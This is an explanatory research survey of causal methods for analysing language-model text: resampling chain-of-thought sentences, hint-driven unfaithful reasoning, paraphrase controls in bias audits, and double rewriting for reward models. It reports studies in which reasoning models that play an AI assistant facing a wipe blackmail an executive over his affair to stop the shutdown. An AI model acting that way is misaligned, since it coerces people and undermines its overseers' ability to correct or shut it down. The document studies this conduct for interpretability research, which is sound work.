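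The generated text also does not reveal a mistaken graph. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, Bynum and Cho (2024) use a language model for every equation of a causal model, not only the one that generates the text. The user draws the graph and lists a few possible sentences for each variable. To choose a variable's value, the language model sees only the sentences for that variable's direct causes and assigns a probability to each option. In one example, the weather affects both whether a runner goes to the gym and the runner's marathon time. In another, the gym and the marathon time affect the weather. GPT-2 produced data with the pattern of correlations that each graph implies, even though the second graph is absurd.

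The equations can vary as much as the graph. Bynum and Cho used a graph of 14 variables about breast cancer, with ten phrasings of each, to ask how the level of a tumour protein affects the choice of a particular drug treatment. With GPT-2 the average effect was close to zero, and with Llama 3 8B a higher level always made the treatment more likely. They present this method as a way to audit what a language model has learned about causes. In a benchmark built from generated data, replacing the language model can therefore change the effects even when the graph and the facts stay the same.

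## The view that replacement text should be sampled from the model itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything they write after it. To find out whether a sentence in the reasoning affected the answer, a researcher can replace it and let the model continue from there. The view in this section is that the replacement should come from the model itself. The researcher returns to the point just before the sentence, has the model continue many times, and uses the sentences it writes as replacements. Researchers call such text on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and call other text off-policy.

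Let Q be the question, S₁ to S_n the sentences of the reasoning, and A the answer. The causal model is

S_i = f(Q, S₁, …, S_{i−1}, U_i)
A = g(Q, S₁, …, S_n, U_A)

where the noise terms are the sampler's random numbers. Replacing sentence i is the intervention do(S_i = s′), after which the model writes all later sentences again. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses this notation for edits that contradict the original sentence. The notation allows any sentence as s′, so the dispute is about which ones to choose.

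### Edits from outside the model

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a 175-billion-parameter model used its reasoning when answering eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut the reasoning off early, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots, or put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue.

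One question said that 30% of the Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The altered reasoning used 20% instead of 24%. The model continued from there, got 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. A second language model wrote the mistakes, though people often call edits of this kind handwritten. At least 80% of the mistakes were plausible.

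On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time. When an edit has no effect, the model may be ignoring its reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning, recognised the mistake and corrected it. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning matters.

### Resampling from one sentence onward

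*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses the model's own alternatives as replacement text, and tested it on mathematics problems. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to decisions. Its main test was a scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails reveal that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair.

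Macar and colleagues used four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1. They collected 20 chains of thought from each model that led to blackmail, then measured the importance of every sentence S_i as follows.

1. Keep the sentences before S_i and have the model continue 100 times from there. Each continuation begins with a new sentence, T_i.
2. Discard the continuations in which T_i means much the same as S_i.
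3. Have another language model sort the outcomes into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.
4. Compare these outcomes with those of continuations that keep S_i.

In symbols,

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the outcome with S_i in place, A′ is the outcome without it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance measure that Matton and colleagues used. A separate program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the two sentences count as different in meaning if their embeddings are less similar than those of the median pair.

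Suppose that a model blackmails in 80% of continuations after a certain sentence and in 50% after sentences with a different meaning. Counting only blackmail and no blackmail, the importance is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

If the sentence had lowered the rate from 50% to 20%, the figure would be the same, because the measure has no direction.

An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations seem to matter most under this approach. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty matter more than calculations. One likely reason is that a plan often makes the calculation inevitable, so the calculation itself adds little.

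### Removing an idea for good

A model that does not write an idea in one place may write it a few sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that deleting a single step, or replacing it with filler, rarely mattered, and attributed this to redundancy in the reasoning. The experiment left the later steps unchanged, so the model could still read the same content there.

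Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, the number of times they must remove its content before it stops reappearing. They resample from just before the sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning. If it is similar enough, they add one to the count and resample from there. They stop when they find no close match or reach a fixed maximum.

A stricter importance measure uses only the continuations from which the idea is completely absent:

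importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

This solves one problem but may introduce another, because the formula selects continuations by what the model wrote after the intervention. Suppose half of the continuations discuss the affair, then state a plan to threaten Kyle, and end in blackmail, while the other half discuss business and contain neither the plan nor blackmail. Selecting the continuations without the plan leaves only the business half. The plan then seems decisive, even if a model that had discussed the affair would have sent the threat without stating a plan first. In Pearl's terms, the comparison partly reflects observing that the plan is absent rather than setting it to be absent. Setting its absence would mean blocking only the planning sentence and keeping the discussion of the affair.

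### Self-preservation and blackmail

Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" had the lowest resilience in all four models, typically disappearing after one to four rounds. Their strict importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points around an even split. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same evenly divided distribution would typically differ by about 0.01 by chance, so the figures are compatible with no effect. Planning sentences had higher strict importance. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision comes from recognising the leverage over Kyle and making a plan, and that the statements about survival are closer to rationalisations.

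This is good evidence about those sentences but weaker evidence about the motive. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt. One published example of a planning sentence is a plan to expose Kyle's affair "unless he cancels the wipe", which includes the aim of preventing the shutdown. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes and do not treat the result as definitive.

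### Sampled and written sentences compared

To compare on-policy and off-policy text directly, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They came from four sources: people, other models, the same model in a different context, and the same model at the point in its reasoning where the sentence would go. For the last kind, the researchers sampled a batch of sentences and kept those whose embeddings were close to the intended meaning.

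They first looked at the immediate effect, in the 128 characters on either side of the inserted sentence. The model could continue as if the sentence were not there, acknowledge it but keep the same plan, or change the plan. The table also gives the results of a similar experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Acknowledged | Plan shift |
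| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. This was mostly because it acknowledged them more often, as they changed its plan only slightly more often. The gap in plan changes was larger in a second scenario, where the model could report misconduct to others. There, resampled sentences changed the plan 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% to 78.5% for the rest.

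The final decisions differed much more. Off-policy insertions mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing almost unchanged, while some resampled ones eliminated the behaviour. This is odd given the similar rates of plan shifts, but 128 characters is only about twenty words, and a model may drop its plan for a sentence or two and then return to it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest, in slides for a conference talk also called *Thought Branches*, that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model treats a sentence as "not me" or "not relevant" and then ignores or overrides it. Following the plan over a longer stretch of text would test this.

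In the mathematics problems, the pattern for immediate effects partly reversed. Resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect (32.3%) and handwritten ones the least likely (9.2%). However, on a separate 0-to-5 scale for the size of the immediate effect, resampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context, so a model can use them whatever their source.

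### What could explain the difference

As with whole prompts, a sentence's origin cannot matter in itself, because the same text leads to the same distribution of continuations whoever wrote it. The resampled sentences must therefore have differed from the others in wording, meaning or position.

The proposed difference is plausibility, but one of Macar and colleagues' own experiments raises doubts about it. They gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences to insert. These still had less effect than resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues infer that a match with the model's distribution matters more than raw probability. Yet they define on-policy text as text that the model could plausibly have produced, and probability is the obvious measure of that. If likely sentences also fail, plausibility in this sense is at best an incomplete explanation.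 (The agent's sentences may still have been much less likely than typical samples, in which case the experiment says less.)

Relevance to the preceding text is another possible explanation for the advantage of resampled insertions. In one example, the model's reasoning had just included a fact from the emails, that only Kyle could start the wipe. The handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which hardly makes sense there, and the model continued as if it were absent. In another, the reasoning had raised the possibility that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled insertion was "However, that's speculative", which refers to a specific weakness in that idea. A person who had read the reasoning could have written this too, so the advantage may come from fitting the context, which does not require sampling. These examples are only suggestive, though. Macar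 and colleagues show the same resampled sentence after the same text twice, and the model changed its plan in one case and continued as if the sentence were absent in the other.

The sentences may also differ in strength. "Is this ethical?" and "This is unethical, so I won't do it" concern the same subject and may have similar embeddings, but the second almost states the decision. If sampling produces more sentences of the second kind, it will have larger effects for that reason alone. The few published examples of resampled sentences are fairly mild, which is limited evidence against this.

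The choice of positions does not explain the gap. The main comparison used the five positions in each chain with the highest importance scores, where resampling is known to change the outcome, but Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern at random positions. A subtler bias could remain. Sampling can find a sentence of doubt only where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and the model's decision may be less settled there than at points where such a sentence has to be written for it.

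Wording can affect a model even when the meaning stays nearly the same. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models on problems that all of them had solved. They used seven kinds of edit, including random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical fact. The models usually recovered, and larger models did so more reliably. But accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning. The paraphrases removed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models correct themselves. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model wrote only a few sentences and had not been trained for long reasoning as later models were. "Let me check" is also arguably part of the content, so the 2026 experiment does not fully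 separate wording from meaning.

Off-policy text can also have large effects. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that fitted the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that fitted the prompt. The model had to choose immediately, so it could not correct itself, and the transplanted passage was long, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted one sentence. The result is therefore compatible with the error-correction explanation, but it rules out the simpler idea that models ignore text they would not have written.

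The comparison in *Thought Branches* supports resampling as a practical way to find sentences that change decisions in these scenarios. It doesn't establish that these sentences work because they are plausible. A better test would pair each resampled sentence with written ones for the same position, have people who don't know the source rate their relevance and strength, and measure how likely the model was to write each one. If the two kinds of sentence still differed in effect after matching for relevance and strength, and the difference shrank as the written sentences became more likely, plausibility would be the best explanation.

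### Influences that the reasoning does not mention

Sampling also makes it possible to study influences that never appear in the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the suggested answer was wrong. They selected 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They then transplanted its first i sentences into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue 100 times, and repeated this for every i. The quantity they estimated is

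P(A | do(Q = question without hint), do(S₁, …, S_i = sentences written with the hint))

The hint can affect the answer here only through those i sentences. The more of them the researchers transplanted, the more often the model chose the suggested answer, usually with no sudden jump. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall. One sign of this is that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint.

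*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent rerun on two smaller models, found only 38 different questions among the 47 problems in the source data. It removed the duplicates and then calculated the effect of transplanting a complete chain from the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Model that continues the text | Suggested answer with no transplant | Suggested answer after the full transplant |
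| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters (original data) | 30% | 99% |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | 29% | 93% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 31% | 77% |

All this transplanted text is off-policy under Macar and colleagues' definition, because it comes from another context or another model. Its large effects are another reason to doubt that off-policy text generally has weak effects.

The rerun also transplanted correct reasoning written without a hint, which raised the rate of correct answers by about as much. The smaller models thus tended to follow whatever reasoning they received. On 13 of 35 questions, Qwen3 followed only one of the two chains, usually the one that agreed with the answer it already favoured. The increase in the original experiment is therefore not specific to hints. A chain chosen because it ends in a certain answer will lead towards that answer, and the unhinted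 model reached the same wrong answers about 30% of the time on its own. Isolating the hint's influence on the reasoning would require comparing hinted and unhinted chains that were not selected by their answers, as the count of "Wait" does.

*Thought Branches* samples chains in this way in a study of job applications. Qwen3-8B was given eight CVs for an IT job, under names that suggested different sexes and ethnicities, and decided whether to interview each applicant. For each CV and name, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought and resampled once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences and calculated how much each group changed the rate of interviews. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points for one CV, and "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered it by 5.9 points for another. Sentences that favoured an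 interview were somewhat more common for Black women than for White men (a correlation of 0.25).

A regression attributed 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups to which sentences appeared. The regression used observed chains, without resampling. A sentence may appear in a chain because of earlier sentences that also affect the decision, so the regression may attribute their effects to it.

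### Thoughts the model almost never has

Resampling can only use what the model writes. If a thought appears in one continuation in a thousand, 100 continuations will miss it about 90% of the time. Positivity technically holds, because a language model gives every string some probability, but in practice the samples usually contain no such case. A developer may want to know what a model would do if it concluded that its instructions were forged, or that its user was lying. If the model almost never writes such a thought unprompted, the developer has to write it or change the prompt. Once a model has adopted a plan, resampling may also keep producing the same plan in different words.

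The same difficulty arises for sentences that the model nearly always writes. Suppose that it states a plan in 99 of 100 continuations and always blackmails afterwards, but blackmails only 20% of the time without the plan. The importance measure then depends on a single continuation. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, criticise it for this instability and for its lack of direction. They prefer a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

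advantage = P(final answer | text up to and including the sentence) − P(final answer | text before the sentence)

This method requires no judgement about which sentences are similar, and it shows whether a sentence made the final answer more or less likely. In one mathematics problem, the first of two almost identical sentences about checking for errors changed nothing, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps that changed the probability much were rare. In a small Qwen model with extended reasoning turned off, only 1.8% of steps counted as changing it by more than ten points.

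The advantage, however, measures how much difference it made that the model happened to write the sentence on this occasion. In the blackmail example it is only 1 − 0.992 = 0.008, because the model was almost certain to state the plan anyway. Testing whether the plan is necessary for blackmail requires comparing cases with and without it, however rarely the model leaves it out. Du and colleagues accept that a logically necessary step can have no advantage, and regard this as correct for their purpose.

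A rise after a sentence may also have little to do with that sentence. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from points in a chain of thought with starting from scratch, using the same total amount of computation. In all but 1 of 178 comparisons, a fresh start could match the value of every point in the chain. This criticism concerns success at solving problems, and it applies less clearly to choices such as blackmail, where there is no correct answer that more computation would help find.

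Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The mathematics chains in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating over 14,000 for a typical chain. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model while it works.

Some questions can be tested only with text that the model would not write. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a model fill in a checklist or a similar structure before it makes a decision. The experimenters then change an entry so that a different decision becomes correct, and test whether the model switches to that decision. Sampled replacements are of little use here, because a model that fills in checklists properly will rarely produce one that contradicts the case it was given.

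## Does a text edit change only what it is meant to change?

Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt sets those tokens exactly. For researchers who treat the network as its own causal model, that edit is the whole intervention, and the change in output is its effect. Researchers who want to set a fact, such as a patient's gender, can do so only by changing tokens, which usually also changes the text's wording, length or style. The network may respond to any of these changes. Replacing a sentence of a model's reasoning raises the same problem, because the new sentence differs from the old one in more than its meaning.

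### One fact in many wordings

Epidemiologists know this problem from treatments such as surgery, where the outcome may depend on the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome when treatment a takes the form of version k, for example when surgeon k operates. Studies usually assume that

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

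for every person and any two versions k and k′ of the same treatment. This assumption, treatment variation irrelevance, says that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. It often fails for compound treatments, which are treatments that people can carry out in many ways. The example in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) is the prevention of obesity.

*Compared to What?* applies the idea to prompts. Suppose a model refers 60% of patients to a specialist when the note describes "a 54-year-old man" (the figures are invented). It refers 58% when the note says "woman" instead, 66% when it says "female" and 50% when it says "lady". The effect of gender is −2, +6 or −10 percentage points, depending on the word.

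VanderWeele and Hernan show that one can still define an average effect,

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

where K(a) is the version that a person would receive under treatment a. This suits a patient who can choose whether to have surgery but not who performs it. A hospital could likewise average over the words that its own doctors use. If they write "woman" 80% of the time, "female" 15% and "lady" 5%, the average effect is −1.2 points. A researcher whose editing program always writes "female" would report +6 for the same model. Both figures are correct for their own mix of wordings, but only the first tells the hospital what to expect.

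A stricter response is to discuss an effect only after specifying the exact intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that obesity and male gender would then no longer count as causes. The same objection applies to text, because an audit that could only report the effect of replacing one word with another would not answer the hospital's question.

### When the text determines the concept

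Researchers also want to hold the rest of the text constant, which raises a positivity problem specific to text. Suppose someone wants to learn from old emails whether politeness brings faster replies. Polite emails may also be better written or concern easier matters, so the researcher has to adjust for everything in the text that is correlated with politeness and affects the reply. The researcher can't simply adjust for the whole text, because the back-door formula would then require polite and rude emails with identical text. No such emails can exist, since the text determines whether an email is polite.

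Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that positivity, also called overlap, only appears to fail. They divide the text into parts that reflect only politeness and parts that also reflect other things, such as the topic. An analysis needs to adjust only for the second kind. Without the purely polite phrases, a reader can't tell for certain whether an email was polite, so positivity can hold.

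Nobody knows in advance which words belong to which part. Gui and Veitch therefore work with predicted outcomes. Let A be 1 for a polite email and 0 for a rude one, let X be the text, and let Q(a, X) be the expected outcome given A = a and X. Their target is the average over polite emails of

Q(1, X) − Q(0, X)

They prove that, under their assumptions, adjusting for the two numbers Q(0, X) and Q(1, X) is enough. A polite email and a rude one can have the same two numbers, even though they cannot have the same text.

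1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, with one output for polite emails and another for rude ones.
2. Estimate how likely an email is to be polite, given only its two predictions.
3. Use these probabilities to reweight the rude emails so that they are comparable with the polite ones, and correct the predicted effect by the errors that the model made on actual outcomes.

They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect of a positive review. In seven of eight settings, its average error was smaller than that of a simpler method that uses only the predictions. When the true effect was 0 or 1, the new method's errors were 0.002 to 0.114, compared with 0.076 to 0.563 for the simpler method. The simpler method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect at most 2% of the time. The new method's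 intervals contained it 57% to 87% of the time, still short of 95%.

They also analysed real complaints to a consumer finance regulator. Before adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase. Nobody knows the true effect, and the estimate depends on an extrapolation. For a polite complaint, Q(0, X) is the expected outcome if the same complaint had been rude, but the output that predicts it was trained only on rude complaints. The prediction will be right only if it doesn't depend on phrases that convey only politeness, as the assumed division of the text requires.

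A researcher can avoid this extrapolation by rewriting the complaint and running the network on the new version. But they still have to decide which parts of the complaint count as politeness and which parts to hold constant.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, show that this decision involves a trade-off. They define the isolated effect of an attribute, such as internet slang, as the difference it makes when the rest of the language has the same distribution with and without it. To estimate this from existing texts, they give each text a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its attribute, given a summary of the rest. A detailed summary leaves out little that matters to the reader, but it may nearly determine the attribute. If a text contains slang although the summary implied only a 1% chance of it, that text counts 100 times, and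 a few such texts can dominate the result. A crude summary avoids extreme weights but omits more of the language that affects the outcome. The size of the resulting error satisfies

error² ≤ σ² ν² C_Y² C_D²

where σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome and ν² is the average squared weight. The researcher has to choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the omitted language would add to the predictions and the weights. The data do not supply them, so the bound shows how strong an omission would have to be to overturn a result, but not whether such an omission exists.

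### Paraphrasing as a control

*Compared to What?* tests edited prompts more directly, by making another edit of similar size that should not matter and comparing the results. Its first test used 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis for which the patient's gender should be irrelevant. Swapping all the gendered words changed 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers, while paraphrasing one randomly chosen sentence changed 14.1%. If the two kinds of edit were equally disruptive, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time.

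A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often. Gender swaps changed 7.4% of its answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%, and for this model the difference was statistically significant. The figures of 14.9% and 14.1% are therefore evidence about the smaller model only.

For each gender swap, the researchers calculated the share of tokens it changed, then gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to paraphrase the original with a share of changes within half a percentage point of that. Matching the shares is important because paraphrases that change more tokens have larger effects. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. As a second control, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

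They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a collection of 100 patient descriptions from which Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that gender and writing style influenced models more than they influenced human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes/no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to visit a clinic, and whether to order tests or a referral. The four kinds of edit swapped gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or added colourful language. Comparing these edits with the matched paraphrases on five measures of change required 120 tests. Because some of so many tests would give false positives by chance, the reanalysis used a significance threshold of about 0.004 instead of the usual 0.05.

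Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests was significant, and the gender edits also had no significant effect when compared with the irrelevant sentence. The style edits often had a significant effect in that comparison, but they changed over half the tokens in a typical description, so an added sentence is a poor match for them. The paraphrases also often failed to match the larger edits. For edits that changed more than 20% of tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the half-point tolerance, compared with 196 of 200 for the gender edits.

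Two checks support the procedure. In the first, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers changed 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and the method easily detected this effect. In the second, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. Nearly all the measures correctly showed no significant effect on the answers.

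A simpler control is to run the unchanged prompt several times, since sampling alone can change an answer. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated sampling would produce. These included gender swaps on two of the three questions with the larger model. Twelve of the 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrases. The two comparisons use different test statistics, which may explain part of this difference.

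A gender swap and a paraphrase can change a model's answers at similar rates for different reasons. The swap might change 15% of answers entirely because of gender, while the paraphrase changes 14% because of its wording. Comparing the rates shows that the model is about as sensitive to gender as to ordinary rewording, but not that rewording explains its response to gender.

The paraphrases may also change the meaning. In one example, a patient's "somewhat intense" ache became "fairly intense", which could reasonably affect a medical decision. The researchers acknowledge that such changes raise the threshold a gender effect has to exceed, and that their medical samples are small. They treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of paraphrasing, not as proof that gender has no effect.

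### Size and direction

The choice of measure also affects which effects a test can find.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | Answers before and after the edit | Changes in probability that leave the answer the same |
| Mutual information and the phi coefficient | How well the old answers predict the new ones | The same changes, and nearly everything if almost all answers are alike |
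| Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence | The probabilities of the answers to each prompt | Whether the changes favour one group |
| Regression coefficient | The average change in a stated direction | Effects that go up for some texts and down for others |

(Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of Kullback–Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to 1.)

An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 changes the divergences but not the flip rate. On the question about tests and referrals, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions. In simulations based on those answers, mutual information and the phi coefficient never detected an effect of any size, while the divergences still worked.

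The divergences ignore direction, however, so random changes can hide a consistent bias. Suppose that every edit moves the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no") up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 3, and that describing the patient as a woman also lowers them by 0.5. The average squared change is then 9 for paraphrases and 9.25 for gender edits. With 1,000 texts, this gap is about 0.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. The average signed change is 0 for paraphrases and −0.5 for gender edits, a gap of about 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

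Something close to this happened with Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The researchers gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. They swapped the gender in each one and fitted the equation

change relative to paraphrase = β × direction + error

with direction +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The coefficient β was −0.49 for the larger model and −0.52 for the smaller one, so making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so this shift rarely changed an answer. For the larger model, the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significantly higher, but the regression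 still clearly found the bias.

Swapping in both directions also removes any effect that the two kinds of swap share. If swapping itself raises the log-odds by c, the change is c − 0.5 for a swap to female and c + 0.5 for a swap to male. Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result gives −0.5 for any value of c.

The 60 gender tests on MedPerturb did not include this regression, so they do not rule out a small, consistent bias like the one in the biographies, especially with only 100 patients. The same applies to the reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes decisions about people. Changing the person from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 changes to gender, race or age had a significant effect compared with paraphrases, but none of the five measures captured whether the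 change favoured the person. The researchers also recorded the log-odds for the paraphrases, so they could test whether paraphrasing raised the log-odds by about 1.00 too. If paraphrases raised and lowered them about equally, the shift for race would be evidence of a real effect that the published tests missed.

### Rewriting twice

A paraphrase control measures how much rewording changes a model's output, but it does not remove that effect from the estimate. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to remove it. The paper studies reward models, which developers use to score a language model's responses when training it. To test whether a reward model favours positive sentiment, one can have GPT-4o rewrite each response with the opposite sentiment and compare the scores. But GPT-4o also corrects typos without being asked, so the comparison mixes the effect of changing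 the sentiment with the effect of correcting the typos.

Their method rewrites the response again to restore the original sentiment, and compares the first rewrite with the second. Both rewrites lack typos. Let w be the attribute of interest, z the features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and e the features that it may change by accident. The method works if two assumptions hold.

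- The accidental features of a rewrite come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes w.
- The reward is a sum, g(w, z) + h(e), so the effect of the accidental features does not depend on w or z.

For a response that starts with w = 1, the three rewards are

original: g(1, z) + h(e₀)
first rewrite: g(0, z) + h(e₁)
second rewrite: g(1, z) + h(e₂)

Subtracting the first rewrite from the original gives

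g(1, z) − g(0, z) + h(e₀) − h(e₁)

The last two terms are the error, because e₀ comes from the original writer and e₁ from GPT-4o. Subtracting the first rewrite from the second gives

g(1, z) − g(0, z) + h(e₂) − h(e₁)

Now e₁ and e₂ both come from GPT-4o and have the same distribution, so h(e₂) − h(e₁) averages to zero over many responses, even though the two errors may differ in any one case.

Suppose that positive reviews earn 3 points, negative ones earn 1, and typos cost 2.

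| Text | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Positive | Yes | 1 |
| First rewrite | Negative | No | 1 |
| Second rewrite | Positive | No | 3 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that sentiment has no effect, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 2. A control rewrite that fixed the typos but kept the sentiment positive would serve the same purpose as the second rewrite. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting biased reward models, uses such matched controls for attributes like verbosity.

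Reber and colleagues tested the method by estimating how beginning a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, where they had good reason to expect no effect. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored an initial vowel. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2 points, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The test favours the method because GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction, which satisfies the first assumption almost automatically.

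They also estimated the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, which should be close to zero. They sampled about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then showed a large effect. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

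On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' bias towards long responses may be mainly an artefact of plain comparisons. One model designed to reduce that bias had improved less than it seemed to.

### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes different accidental changes in each direction. Suppose GPT-4o adds a sentence whenever it makes a review positive, but not when it makes one negative, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for the added sentence. In the table above, the second rewrite would then score 3.5, and the estimated effect of sentiment would be 2.5 instead of 2. Using more reviews would not remove the error, because it occurs every time.

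Reber and colleagues suggest checking for uncancelled errors by varying how strongly two attributes are correlated in the data, as they did with length and sentiment. If the estimate changes, something is wrong. But an estimate can also be wrong without changing. This check would not detect the extra sentence, because that sentence adds 0.5 to the estimate however the reviews are sampled.

The second assumption fails if typos matter more in one kind of review. Suppose they lower the score by 2 points in positive reviews and have no effect in negative ones. Changing the sentiment of the original review, with its typos, then makes no difference, because both versions score 1. Double rewriting still gives 2, the effect for a review without typos. It measures the effect of sentiment on text written the way GPT-4o writes, which may differ from the effect on text written by people.

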